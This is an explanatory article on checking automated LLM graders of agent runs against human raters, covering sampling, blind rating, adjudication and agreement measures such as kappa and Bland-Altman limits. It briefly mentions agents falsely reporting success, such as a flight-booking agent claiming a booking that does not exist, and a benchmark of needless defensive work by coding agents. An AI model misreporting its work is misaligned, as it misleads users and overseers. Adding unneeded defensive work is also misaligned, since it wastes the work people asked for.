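# Checking automated agent graders against human raters

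## Agent graders and how they are compared with human raters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database or a code interpreter and responding to the results. An automated agent grader is a program, usually another language model, that reads the record of an agent's run and scores it. Papers also call it a judge, a verifier or a reward model. Developers use its scores to rank agents, to pick runs for training data and to reward an agent during reinforcement learning, so a systematic error in the grader affects both the rankings and the agents trained using its scores. The usual check is to have people score some of the same runs and see where their scores differ from the grader's.

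### What a trajectory holds

The full record of one run is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write it for web agents as a sequence:

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

Each o is an observation of the browser (a screenshot plus the page's structure as text), each r is the agent's stated reason for its next move, and each a is the move itself. The user's instruction comes first, and many runs end with a written answer. For an agent that calls functions instead of clicking, the observations are what the functions return.

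Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's transcript, or trajectory, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run stops. The two can differ. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the user that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation.

People take a long time to read such records. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on computer-use runs of up to 100 steps on the web, phones and desktops. Three ratings per run, a senior review of the disputed runs and a recheck of the hardest ones took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 usable runs, or about 47 minutes each. The researchers estimate that training a reward model takes about a hundred times as many labels. At the same rate, that would take 80,000 hours, so people score a sample and the grader scores the rest.

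### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a fixed rule or test script that compares the final answer with a stored string, checks a web address, queries a database or runs a test suite. Scripts are fast and cheap and give the same result every time, but they reject valid solutions that their writers did not foresee. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that the scripts of five benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. The error rate depended heavily on what the script checked. Answer matching on WebArena, a set of web tasks, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while the checks on WorkArena, which read specific records and fields in a business database, produced no detected errors in 24 runs.

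A language model grading from the transcript can accept an unexpected route to the goal, and it can score open-ended work that nobody could write a test for. Its prompt contains the instruction, the rubric (the written criteria for each score) and the agent's trajectory, often shortened. In the standard set-up of Sun and colleagues, the grader gets the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the last five screenshots. Such graders are less consistent than scripts. Rerunning the same model on the same input, with some sampling randomness, changed 6–9% of verdicts.

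Some graders are agents themselves. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes them from models that only read. A model that only reads computes a verdict ŷ = J(x, C) from the run x and a fixed context C. An agentic grader repeatedly chooses a check, such as opening a file, querying a database or rerunning the graded agent's code, and adds the result to its findings. It bases its verdict on the accumulated findings. This matters when the log lacks the decisive evidence, as in the flight example. Agentic grading costs more, and it requires an environment that still exists, which old collections of trajectories usually lack. The survey compared several agentic graders on benchmarks of human preference and found uneven gains.

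### Outcome, process and separate dimensions

An outcome score records whether the agent completed the task, and a process score records how well it worked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a grader built at Microsoft that reports both. Its outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Its process score is the share of rubric points the agent earned, counting only the criteria that apply to that run. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome. Such cases are common enough to create a large gap between the two pass rates. On one set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 63.5% of a GPT-5 agent's runs on process and 39.9% on outcome.

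The rubric sets the line between judging outcome and judging process. Sun and colleagues told their raters to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was right. The outcome verdict therefore depends partly on process. A rater who did not know this rule would disagree with the grader on some runs even if both had read them correctly.

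Many graders also score several dimensions. The grader in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for agents that act on images by calling tools, marks five criteria as pass or fail: task completion, instruction following, valid tool use, absence of side effects and accuracy of information. A run passes only if it meets all five. Anthropic recommends using a separate grader call for each dimension rather than one call that scores them all. When a grader and a human rater are compared only on their overall verdicts, they count as agreeing even if the grader failed a run for a side effect and the rater failed it for a wrong date.

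### A paired study, step by step

In a paired study, the grader and the raters score the same runs. A random sample of runs reflects the mix that the grader will score in use, but it may include very few runs of rare kinds. The alternative is to stratify the sample by fixing in advance how many runs to take from each group.

Runs can be grouped by agent or by task. Ma and colleagues took 20 runs from each of five agent configurations. The main comparison in *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, used 128 runs from a single configuration, so its agreement figures describe the grader's behaviour on that one agent. Dong and colleagues spread their sample over benchmarks and application types as well as agents.

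The effect of the overall pass rate on agreement is easier to overlook. In *TraceDance* (2026), human raters passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. The actual grader, a panel of language models, agreed 81.0% of the time. One remedy is to sample equal numbers of the grader's passes and failures. For *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two of the paper's authors labelled 100 machine-written workflows, 50 that the grader had passed and 50 that it had failed. A balanced sample no longer has the real mix of passes and failures, so any overall error rate needs reweighting. Sampling only one verdict is worse. Dong and colleagues drew only recorded failures, and they note that their audit can't estimate how often the scripts pass a run that failed.

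The raters need the grader's rubric and some practice with it. Rosset and colleagues started their outside raters on ten practice runs with known answers. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), six raters agreed on how to read the rubric before the main round. Results should exclude practice runs. Dong and colleagues, for example, set aside eight of their 158 runs for calibration.

Raters should not see the grader's scores while they work, because the scores can sway their judgement. *The LLM Effect* (2024) measured this effect in experts who were assigning topics to transcripts rather than grading agents. Their labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see the model's suggestions. Rosset and colleagues measured a similar effect on agent runs. Their raters scored 106 runs blind and then looked at the grader's verdict and rubric scores. Cohen's kappa, which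 measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.39 to 0.63 for outcomes. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the grader.

Rosset and colleagues take this as a sign that the grader caught mistakes people had missed, and one rater's account supports this interpretation. An agent had to find the cheapest Porsche that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose a car even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The rater had trusted the tidy workflow and missed the mistake. But deference to the grader would change the figures in the same direction, and the study's design cannot distinguish the two explanations. Reports of agreement should therefore use the blind scores. The second look is still useful for finding errors in the human labels.

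Each run needs at least two independent human ratings. With only one, nobody can tell a grader's error from a rater's mistake, or measure how much raters disagree about the same run. Raters disagree fairly often. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students rated each run, and pairs of them agreed on success 88.4% of the time. The three raters in *OSReward* were unanimous on 75% of runs.

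Adjudication turns split ratings into one reference label, the verdict that counts as correct. Ma and colleagues took a majority vote. The two experts in *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark for unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, reviewed the trajectory again and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Sun and colleagues sent their 282 split runs to pairs of senior reviewers. Dropping the disputed runs takes less work. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, dropped 6 of its 216 runs, and its grader matched the raters on 202 of the remaining 210, or 96.2%. Counting all six against the grader would give 93.5%, so dropping them made little difference in this case.

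It would have done considerable harm in *OSReward*, where the split runs were a quarter of the total and were also hard for graders. The best grader's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.7% on a subset drawn mostly from them. Whatever the method, the individual ratings are worth keeping alongside the final label, as *AURA-Eval* does, because an adjudicated label doesn't show which runs people found difficult.

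The grader's verdicts are compared with the human raters' run by run. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* study, the human majority passed 44 of 100 runs and the grader passed 34, a gap of ten points. They disagreed on 14 runs. The grader failed 12 that the human majority had passed, and passed 2 that the majority had failed. If the disagreements had split seven and seven, the averages would have matched even though the grader disagreed with the raters just as often.

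Finally, the test runs must be separate from the runs developers used to tune the grader. Otherwise, the agreement partly reflects rules written to fit those runs. Rosset and colleagues developed their grader against 140 runs labelled in-house, where its outcome kappa reached 0.64, then tested it on the 106 runs labelled by outside raters, where kappa was 0.58. The tasks and raters also changed, so tuning may account for only part of that small drop.

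### How much the raters should see

Ma and colleagues had three specialists in tool-calling agents independently label all 100 trajectories without seeing the grader's verdicts. Each rater worked from exactly the same information as the grader, including its instructions, the completion criteria and a list of the changes the agent had made to the database. Pairs of raters agreed on 89% of trajectories on average, with a kappa of 0.78. Four language models graded the same trajectories, and the table compares each model's verdicts with the human majority.

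| Grader | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Passed, of 56 runs the raters failed | Failed, of 44 runs the raters passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.709 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 2 | 18 |

Claude and Qwen agree with human raters almost equally often, but Claude tends to understate success and Qwen to overstate it. Ma and colleagues preferred a grader that understates success, so they made Claude the benchmark's default. They appear to have made that choice using the same 100 runs on which they measured agreement, which would make Claude look slightly better than it is. With so few runs, a 95% interval around 86% agreement runs from about 78% to 91%, so the order of the top three graders could easily be due to chance.

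A second comparison in the study provides much weaker evidence. It tested another grader, which checked whether the simulated user, a language model playing the customer, had behaved plausibly. One person labelled the same 100 runs and passed 90. The grader caught four of the ten failures, but ten cases are too few to show much about how well it works.

Because the raters and the grader had the same evidence, their disagreements in the main comparison are differences of judgement. But if the list of database changes had left something out, the raters and the grader would have made the same mistake, and the study would have counted it as agreement. Lù and colleagues let their raters open the web environment whenever the screenshots were inconclusive. Those raters could see evidence that the grader lacked, so a disagreement may mean either that the grader misread the record or that the record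 never contained the answer. Equal evidence suits a developer deciding whether to rewrite the grader's prompt, but finding out whether the scores are true requires raters who can see more than the grader.

Rerunning the grader with more evidence can help show whether its errors come from missing evidence or from misreading the evidence it has. The raters in *OSReward* read every screenshot, while the graders saw only the last five. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of screenshots the graders saw from one to sixteen, each grader's accuracy moved by two or three points with no trend. This suggests that most of the errors came from misreading the evidence the graders already had, although some runs have a hundred steps, so sixteen screenshots can still miss the decisive one.

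## Measures of agreement and what each one hides

In a paired study, gᵢ is the grader's score for run i, hᵢ is the raters' score, and dᵢ = gᵢ − hᵢ is the signed difference. Measures of agreement reduce these pairs to one or two numbers, and graders with quite different faults can get the same number.

### The size, direction and spread of the gap

The mean absolute difference tells a developer how far the grader typically is from the raters. It ignores direction:

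mean absolute difference = (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|

where n is the number of runs. The mean signed difference shows whether the grader is lenient or harsh overall:

d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

The mean absolute difference and the mean signed difference are equal in size only when all the errors point the same way, so reporting both shows how one-sided the errors are. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average of nine human raters. Llama 3 8B had a mean absolute difference of 27.7 and a mean signed difference of +23.0, which implies that over-scoring made up about 92% of its total absolute difference. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 18.6 and +9.5, so over-scoring made up about 76%, and the rest came from answers it scored too harshly.

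Neither average shows how much the gap varies from run to run. The standard deviation of the differences does:

s = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, turned this into a range that they called the limits of agreement:

d̄ − 1.96s to d̄ + 1.96s

If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall within the limits. The limits are in the same units as the score, so a developer can compare them with a difference that matters in practice, such as the gap between two agents' scores on a leaderboard. Bland and Altman advise deciding how large a difference is acceptable before collecting the data.

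Bland and Altman's example compared two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Across 17 people, the mean difference was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. The limits of agreement, set two standard deviations (rounded up from 1.96) either side of the mean difference, were about −80 and +76, on readings that mostly lay between 400 and 650. The meters agreed closely on average but differed too much on individuals for clinical use. The limits are also uncertain in a small sample. Each has a standard error of about √(3s²/n), where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of people. The 95% interval for the lower limit ran from −114 to −45.

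The same pattern appears when language models do the scoring. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared a model's ratings of search results with human ratings. The average gap was about 0.28 points, but the limits of agreement ran from about −2.1 to 1.62, a width of 3.7 points. The direction of the bias is unclear because the midpoint of those limits is negative and the reported average is positive, though the spread is large in either case.

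### Two graders with the same average gap

Suppose raters score ten runs on a 100-point scale and two graders score the same runs. The numbers are invented.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Grader A | 17 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Grader B | 62 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 |

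Over ten runs, Grader A scores every run 5 points too high, while Grader B is exact on nine and 50 points too high on the first. Both have a total error of 50 points, all of it upwards, so both averages are 5.

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 5 | 5 |
| Mean signed difference | +5 | +5 |
| Standard deviation of differences | 0 | 15.8 |
| Limits of agreement | 5 to 5 | −26 to 36 |
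| Exact agreement | 0% | 90% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute difference after subtracting 5 from every score | 0 | 9 |

Nine of B's differences lie 5 below the mean and one lies 45 above it, so their standard deviation is √[(9 × 25 + 2,025) / 9] = √250 ≈ 15.8.

A ranks the runs correctly, and subtracting 5 from its scores makes them all exact. Subtracting 5 from B's scores brings the mean signed difference to zero, but it makes nine correct scores wrong and leaves the tenth 45 points too high. B also ranks the worst of the ten runs fifth. If developers used B to select training data and kept every run that scored 60 or more, they would include the run that the raters liked least.

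B's limits also need care, because they can be misread as showing that B sometimes scores a run 26 points too low, which it never does, and its one real error lies outside them. The 95% interpretation fails when a few differences are far larger than the rest. Bland and Altman recommend drawing a histogram of the differences to check for this, and plotting each difference against the average of the two scores to see whether the differences change along the scale. For agent runs, it also makes sense to read the trajectories with the largest differences.

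Something like Grader B seems to occur in published work. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on 68 runs by agents that answer map and travel requests. One of the grader's scores is the share of the user's stated requirements that the agent met. On this measure, the grader came within 0.05 of the human score on 98.4% of runs, with a mean absolute difference of 0.0053 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures fit a grader that matched people on every run but one and misjudged about a third of the requirements on that one. The paper reports no signed difference or standard deviation for this comparison. One bad run in sixty may be acceptable, but readers could not detect it from the mean difference alone.

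### Exact matches and near misses

Exact agreement is the share of runs on which the grader gives the same score as the raters (gᵢ = hᵢ). Within-one-level agreement is the share on which the scores differ by at most one level (|gᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ 1), so it measures how often the grader avoids a large miss. Exact agreement is a poor guide on a fine scale. In the invented example, it favours B by 90% to 0%.

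On a short scale, within-one-level agreement can be high by chance. Two raters who picked levels at random would land within one level of each other 52% of the time on a five-level scale and 62.5% of the time on a four-level scale. High agreement also doesn't distinguish harmless scatter from a consistent bias toward higher or lower scores. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a grader scoring 135 examples on a five-level scale matched the human label exactly on 66.7% and came within one level on 98.5%. It was therefore very rarely off by more than one level, but the two percentages would be the same whether its one-level misses were split evenly between too high and too low or were all too high.

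*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent GPA, a set of graders that score separate dimensions of an agent's work from 0 to 3. Its Execution Efficiency grader, which checks for wasted steps, scored agents consistently lower than humans did. It came within one level of the human score on 94.9% of 59 test trajectories but matched exactly on only 35.6%, even after the researchers merged the two middle levels. They suspect that it marked agents down for faults unrelated to efficiency.

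### Rank correlation

Developers who want to choose the best of several runs may care only about order. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. When no scores tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ Dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where Dᵢ is the difference between a run's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the grader and the raters put the runs in the same order. Pearson's r, which many studies report alongside it, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line.

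Neither correlation changes when a grader adds a constant to every score. If the raters' scores run from 10 to 70 and the grader scores every run 30 points higher, both correlations are exactly 1, yet with a pass mark of 60 the grader passes runs that the raters scored at 30. Correlation can also be high when the individual errors are large and irregular, as with the two breathing meters, which had an r of 0.94.

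Correlation also depends on the range of quality in the sample. When Bland and Altman split the same data by reading, r was 0.88 among people below 500 and 0.90 among those above, both lower than the 0.94 for everyone together. The meters were just as accurate as before, but r fell because high values are harder to tell from low ones when the range is narrower. In an agent study, mixing a very weak agent with a very strong one would raise the correlation for the same reason, even if the grader could not rank the runs of either agent.

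Conversely, a low correlation may mean only that the human scores barely varied. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), models and people scored whether two records described the same thing. Rank correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 for pairs that did not match but only 0.23 to 0.41 for pairs that did. The human raters had given every matching pair a high score, which according to the paper is enough to lower a rank correlation. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a five-point scale. Its grader was usually within one point of the average expert, but both gave nearly everything top marks. The same could happen when capable agents do easy tasks, so a correlation is hard to interpret unless the spread of the human scores is reported with it.

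### Cohen's kappa and the success rate

A low success rate inflates raw agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts, as it did in *TraceDance*. Suppose 10 of 100 runs succeed and a grader fails all 100 without reading them. It agrees with the raters on 90. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that unrelated verdicts with the same pass rates would reach:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader passes nothing, so chance agreement is 0 × 0.1 = 0 on passes and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 on failures. Both pₒ and pₑ are therefore 0.9, and kappa is 0. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a textbook example in which two observers each agree with a third on 80% of cases. One always answers "no" and has a kappa of 0, while the other has a kappa of 0.37.

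Kappa still varies with the success rate, though. Bland considers two observers who are each right with probability q, whatever the true answer, and make their errors independently. If a share p of cases are true successes, then:

κ = p(1 − p) / [ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p) ]

If two observers each have a 90% chance of judging any run correctly, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of runs at any success rate. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the runs succeed and 0.39 when a tenth do. A study that samples equal numbers of passes and failures will therefore tend to report a higher kappa than the same grader would get on runs that mostly fail, so comparing kappas across benchmarks with different success rates is risky.

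Kappa should also be reported with a confidence interval. Its standard error is approximately √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)]. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet's kappa of 0.71 in the *MM-ToolSandBox* study, the formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.85. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale of verbal labels, that interval covers parts of "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect". Bland treats such labels only as a rough guide, because how much agreement is enough depends on the assessment's purpose.

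Agreement and kappa may differ for reasons other than chance correction. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of paired chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, a set of such pairs with expert preferences, they report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance correction. Chance correction can't be the whole explanation. If the three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of pairs.

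Ordinary kappa treats a miss of one level as no better than a miss of four. For ordered scores, quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each miss by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

In this formula, k is the number of levels, Oᵢⱼ is the share of runs that the grader put at level i and the raters at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. On a five-level scale, a four-level miss counts as much as sixteen one-level misses. Weighted kappa therefore measures whether the grader avoids large errors better than chance, and it penalizes small errors lightly even when they all point the same way. Suppose the raters use levels 1 to 4 equally often and the grader is always one level higher. Exact agreement is zero, but weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71.

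That leniency matters when a grader compares two agents, because the grader can agree closely with people on individual runs and still favour one agent enough to change the result. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies in which biased graders scored groups of outputs that did not differ. A sound statistical test at the usual threshold should find a difference in only 5% of such studies. On five-level scores, spurious differences were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. On pass-or-fail scores, they were less common at higher kappa, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

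### Two kinds of error, and how they cancel

Some uses of a grader make one kind of error worse than the other. A developer choosing training data mostly wants to keep failed runs out, while one searching for rare successes doesn't want to miss any. If a pass is the positive verdict, true positives (TP) are runs that both the grader and the human raters passed, and true negatives (TN) are runs that both marked as failures. False positives (FP) are runs that the grader passed but the human raters failed, and false negatives (FN) are runs that the grader failed but the human raters passed.

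- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is TP / (TP + FN). Of the runs that the raters passed, how many did the grader pass?
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP). Of the runs that the raters failed, how many did the grader fail?
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP). Of the runs that the grader passed, how many had the raters passed?

The first three rows of the table show these measures for two of the graders Ma and colleagues tested. The last row shows what each grader's precision would be if only 10% of runs succeeded and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

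| Measure | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 32 of 44 (73%) | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Specificity | 54 of 56 (96%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Precision | 32 of 34 (94%) | 41 of 51 (80%) |
| Precision at a 10% success rate | 69% | 37% |

On hard tasks, most of the runs that Qwen passed would be failures. Precision measured on one mix of runs is a poor predictor of precision on another, even if we generously assume that the grader's error rates stay the same.

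Wrong passes (FP) and wrong failures (FN) offset each other in a success rate. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the mean signed difference over n runs is (FP − FN)/n, which is the error in the success rate. The mean absolute difference is (FP + FN)/n, the share of runs on which the two sides disagree. In the same study, Gemini 3.0 Flash got 16 of 100 verdicts wrong, but because 9 were wrong passes and 7 were wrong failures, its success rate was off by two points. That may be good enough for reporting one agent's average, but it is much less reassuring if each verdict is used to reward or penalise an agent during training. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two errors separately, which is also why methods for correcting a success rate use them.

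Papers differ in what they count as positive. In Agent GPA, a positive is an error that the grader flags, so recall is the share of human-annotated errors that the grader caught. On the test trajectories, the Tool Selection grader had a recall of 97% and a precision of 65%. Jia and colleagues found that some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed, so the true precision is probably higher. Recall covers only the errors that the annotators found, so errors that both they and the grader missed don't lower it.

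### Repeatability and accuracy

A grader can also disagree with itself. Jia and colleagues ran each of their graders five times on the same trajectories and measured how well the repeats matched using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between scores for the same trajectory, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if scores were assigned to trajectories at random. Alpha is 1 when repeated scores for each trajectory are identical. The paper reports an average alpha of 0.77, although the values it lists for the six dimensions average 0.82. Both figures indicate that the scores are fairly stable, but neither is evidence that they are right, because the calculation uses no human scores.

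Execution Efficiency was the most repeatable of the six graders, with an alpha of 0.93, but it matched the human score on only 35.6% of trajectories. Logical Consistency, which checks whether each step follows from what came before, had a lower alpha of 0.73 but matched the human score on 88.1%. The efficiency grader seems to have applied a stable standard that differed from the raters'.

Jia and colleagues also used an automated search to rewrite the prompt of their least stable grader, choosing versions whose scores varied less between repeats. Alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81. At least some of the gain came from more detailed rubrics, which may well have made the scores more accurate too. But a grader that gave every run the same mark would show no variation between repeats, so developers who tune for stability need to check the new prompt against human scores.

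Tiwari found an even larger gap between repeatability and agreement with human raters. Llama 3 8B gave the same score three times in a row on 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the human average. Qwen2.5 7B did so on 92.3% of answers, with a correlation of 0.34. The nine raters correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so noise in the human scores can't explain the models' poor results. These were small models scoring single answers. Larger models grading agent trajectories may do much better, but repeatability would not show whether they do. Norman and colleagues also found two judges with test–retest reliability above 0.95 that clearly favoured answers because of the order in which they appeared.

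Models can agree with one another without being accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models scored legal analyses for comprehensiveness. They agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models shared a pattern of their own. That is plausible, but a low correlation with human raters is weak evidence against a grader when the raters hardly agree among themselves, as was the case here. Bland and Altman point out that even a perfect new method will disagree with an old one that gives unstable readings.

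Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, which narrows the limits of agreement, but it does not change any constant bias. In the breathing-meter data, the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8 for single readings and 33.2 for averages of two. If a study averages several grader calls per run and developers then use one call per run, the published limits will be too narrow for the developers' scores.

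## The case for trusting a grader with a small average gap

Many developers compare a grader with human raters once, on a few dozen or a hundred runs, find small gaps, and then let the grader score everything else. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents that deal with users, gives the usual reasons for trusting a grader when it calls its own "reliable, scalable, and cost-effective". Its kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 support the claim of reliability, although they are probably a little high because the paper counted cases as agreement when raters found them ambiguous.

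The time needed for human rating is a strong argument for using an automated grader. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 phone tasks, for a total of 910 runs. At the 47 minutes per run that Sun and colleagues needed for their human labels, rating them all would take over 700 hours, and each new agent would add about 100 more. A team that relied on human scores would have to test far fewer runs, which would increase the sampling error. With 50 human-scored runs, a 40% success rate has a 95% interval of about 14 points either side. A grader that overstates the success rate by three points but scores all 130 of an agent's runs would usually give a more accurate estimate.

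Small errors may also do little damage. If a grader scores some runs a level too high but keeps the runs in the right order, a developer can still find the best one. If it inflates every agent's scores by the same amount, the agents' ranking doesn't change.

### A phone agent trained on a grader's scores

Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Mobile-R1*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate Chinese phone apps from screenshots. In the last of three training stages, the agent attempted whole tasks, and GPT-4o scored each trajectory from 0 (complete failure) to 4 (task done perfectly, with no obvious wasted steps). The agent's reward included this score, divided by 4, and a separate reward for correctly formatted output.

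To check the grader, the researchers took 30 trajectories that GPT-4o had scored, stratified across the five levels. Three raters rescored them using the same rubric, without seeing GPT-4o's scores. They worked only from the screenshots, the agent's reasoning and its actions. The majority label became the human score.

GPT-4o matched the human score on 21 of the 30 runs (70%) and was off by one level on the other nine, so the mean absolute difference was 0.30 levels. The rank correlations were 0.92 (Spearman's) and 0.86 (Kendall's tau), and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.92.

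This check was more careful than many, with blind raters, a shared rubric and several measures. But the paper reports no signed difference, so the grader could have been too generous in all nine misses. It also doesn't report how often the three raters agreed with one another.

### Larger samples and smaller gaps

The gaps in *iPrefBench* are smaller. Each task has about five pass-or-fail criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. Two annotators checked the grader, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 runs. The grader agreed with them on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of task verdicts (kappa 0.94). Each annotator rated a different 50 runs, so Ning and colleagues can't tell how many of the disagreements were human mistakes.

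Agreement was higher for whole tasks than for single criteria, which is surprising because one wrong criterion can overturn a task verdict. The 100 runs would have had about 500 criteria, so the grader and the annotators disagreed on roughly 21, yet only three runs ended with a different verdict. Some disagreements may have fallen in the same run, but a more likely reason is that the agents failed most tasks (the best succeeded on 47.7%), and a run that fails one criterion still fails when the grader misjudges another. This effect would weaken as agents improve, because a run that meets every criterion passes only if the grader judges them all correctly.

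For *MapSatisfyBench*, Bai and colleagues validated a second score besides the share of stated requirements met. It measures how well an answer meets needs the user left unstated, such as public transport for someone who has just arrived by train. The grader's mean absolute difference from the human score was 0.0130 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader came within 0.05 of the human score on 90.6% of runs and within 0.02 on 89.1%. Most of the error therefore probably came from the 9.4% of runs where the grader was off by more than 0.05. The average difference on those runs was at most 0.14.

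The validation set had 68 runs, but the reported percentages fit 63 runs for one score and 64 for the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also compared several grader prompts on the same runs. If they then kept the best prompt, the figures overstate its agreement with human raters. The published agreement figures cover only two of the benchmark's seven measures.

### Thirty runs without a large miss

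In the *Mobile-R1* check, GPT-4o never missed by two levels or more. Suppose a grader makes such a miss on a share p of runs, independently from run to run. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs, the bound is 9.5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates it as 3/n, which gives 10%. Medical researchers use the same reasoning when nobody in a small trial has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works for confidence levels other than 95%. A developer would need about 300 runs without a large miss to lower the bound to 1%.

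The last training stage used 100 tasks, with four attempts per task and two passes through the data, so GPT-4o scored roughly 800 runs. At the upper bound, about 76 of those scores would be off by at least two levels, though the true number may be far lower. If GPT-4o's errors come from borderline cases, one-level misses should greatly outnumber larger ones, as they did in the sample. But large misses can also have other causes, such as a grader accepting an agent's false report of success, and 30 runs are too few to rule out such errors.

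Stratification also means that the bound applies only to a set of runs with the same mix of GPT-4o scores as the sample, and the mix in training changes as the agent learns. If the researchers took six runs from each level, the bound for any single level is 39%. The runs that GPT-4o scored 4 matter most, because training reinforces them most strongly, and the sample would include only six of them.

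The sample's wide spread also raises the weighted kappa. When both sets of scores are spread evenly over five levels, the squared difference between unrelated scores averages 4. The observed average was 0.30, which gives a kappa of 1 − 0.30/4, or about 0.92. If both sets instead had a quarter of the runs at level 1, half at level 2 and a quarter at level 3, the same 30% rate of one-level misses would give a kappa of 0.70.

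### Which errors group normalisation cancels

Gu and colleagues also argue that many scoring errors disappear during training. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each run gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

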